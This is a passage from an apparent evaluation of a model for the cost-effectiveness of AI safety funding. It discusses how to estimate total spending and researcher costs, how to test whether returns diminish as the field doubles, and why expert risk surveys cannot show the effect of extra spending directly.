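The easiest improvement would be a better count of past and expected spending. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar is worth 3.5 times as much if the field's total is $1.5 billion as it is if the total is $5.2 billion. Modelers could work out much of the past total from funders' accounts and staff numbers, although AI companies would have to separate safety work from other research. A better estimate of the cost of a researcher-year would also help, because a donation buys a fifth as much research at $500,000 per researcher-year as at $100,000.

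Evaluators could also use intermediate results to test how returns change as the field grows. The student cites an estimate that the number of technical AI safety staff is growing by about 21% a year, doubling every 3.6 years. If each doubling adds the same amount of useful output, an additional researcher's contribution should halve with each doubling. If returns instead follow a nearly straight line like Jones's, it should barely change. Evaluators could compare the work of similar new researchers before and after a doubling, using blind ratings of papers or the number of safety methods that companies adopt.

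This test has two limits. Better AI tools could raise output per researcher while the returns to extra staff are falling, so the comparison would have to allow for them. Even if output per researcher stayed constant, the amount of risk each unit of output removes would be unknown, so the test could reject a curve without showing how high the right one should be.

Surveys of experts are unlikely to show the effect of a doubling directly, because a forecaster's estimate can shift by far more than the effect itself. A 5% relative cut would lower a 45% risk to about 43%, while Dalrymple's estimate fell by almost 40 percentage points in a single revision. Asking the same forecasters to estimate risk at different levels of safety spending would at least show what returns they expect. Their answers would still be judgements, but modellers could use them instead of a percentage suggested in a forum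 comment.
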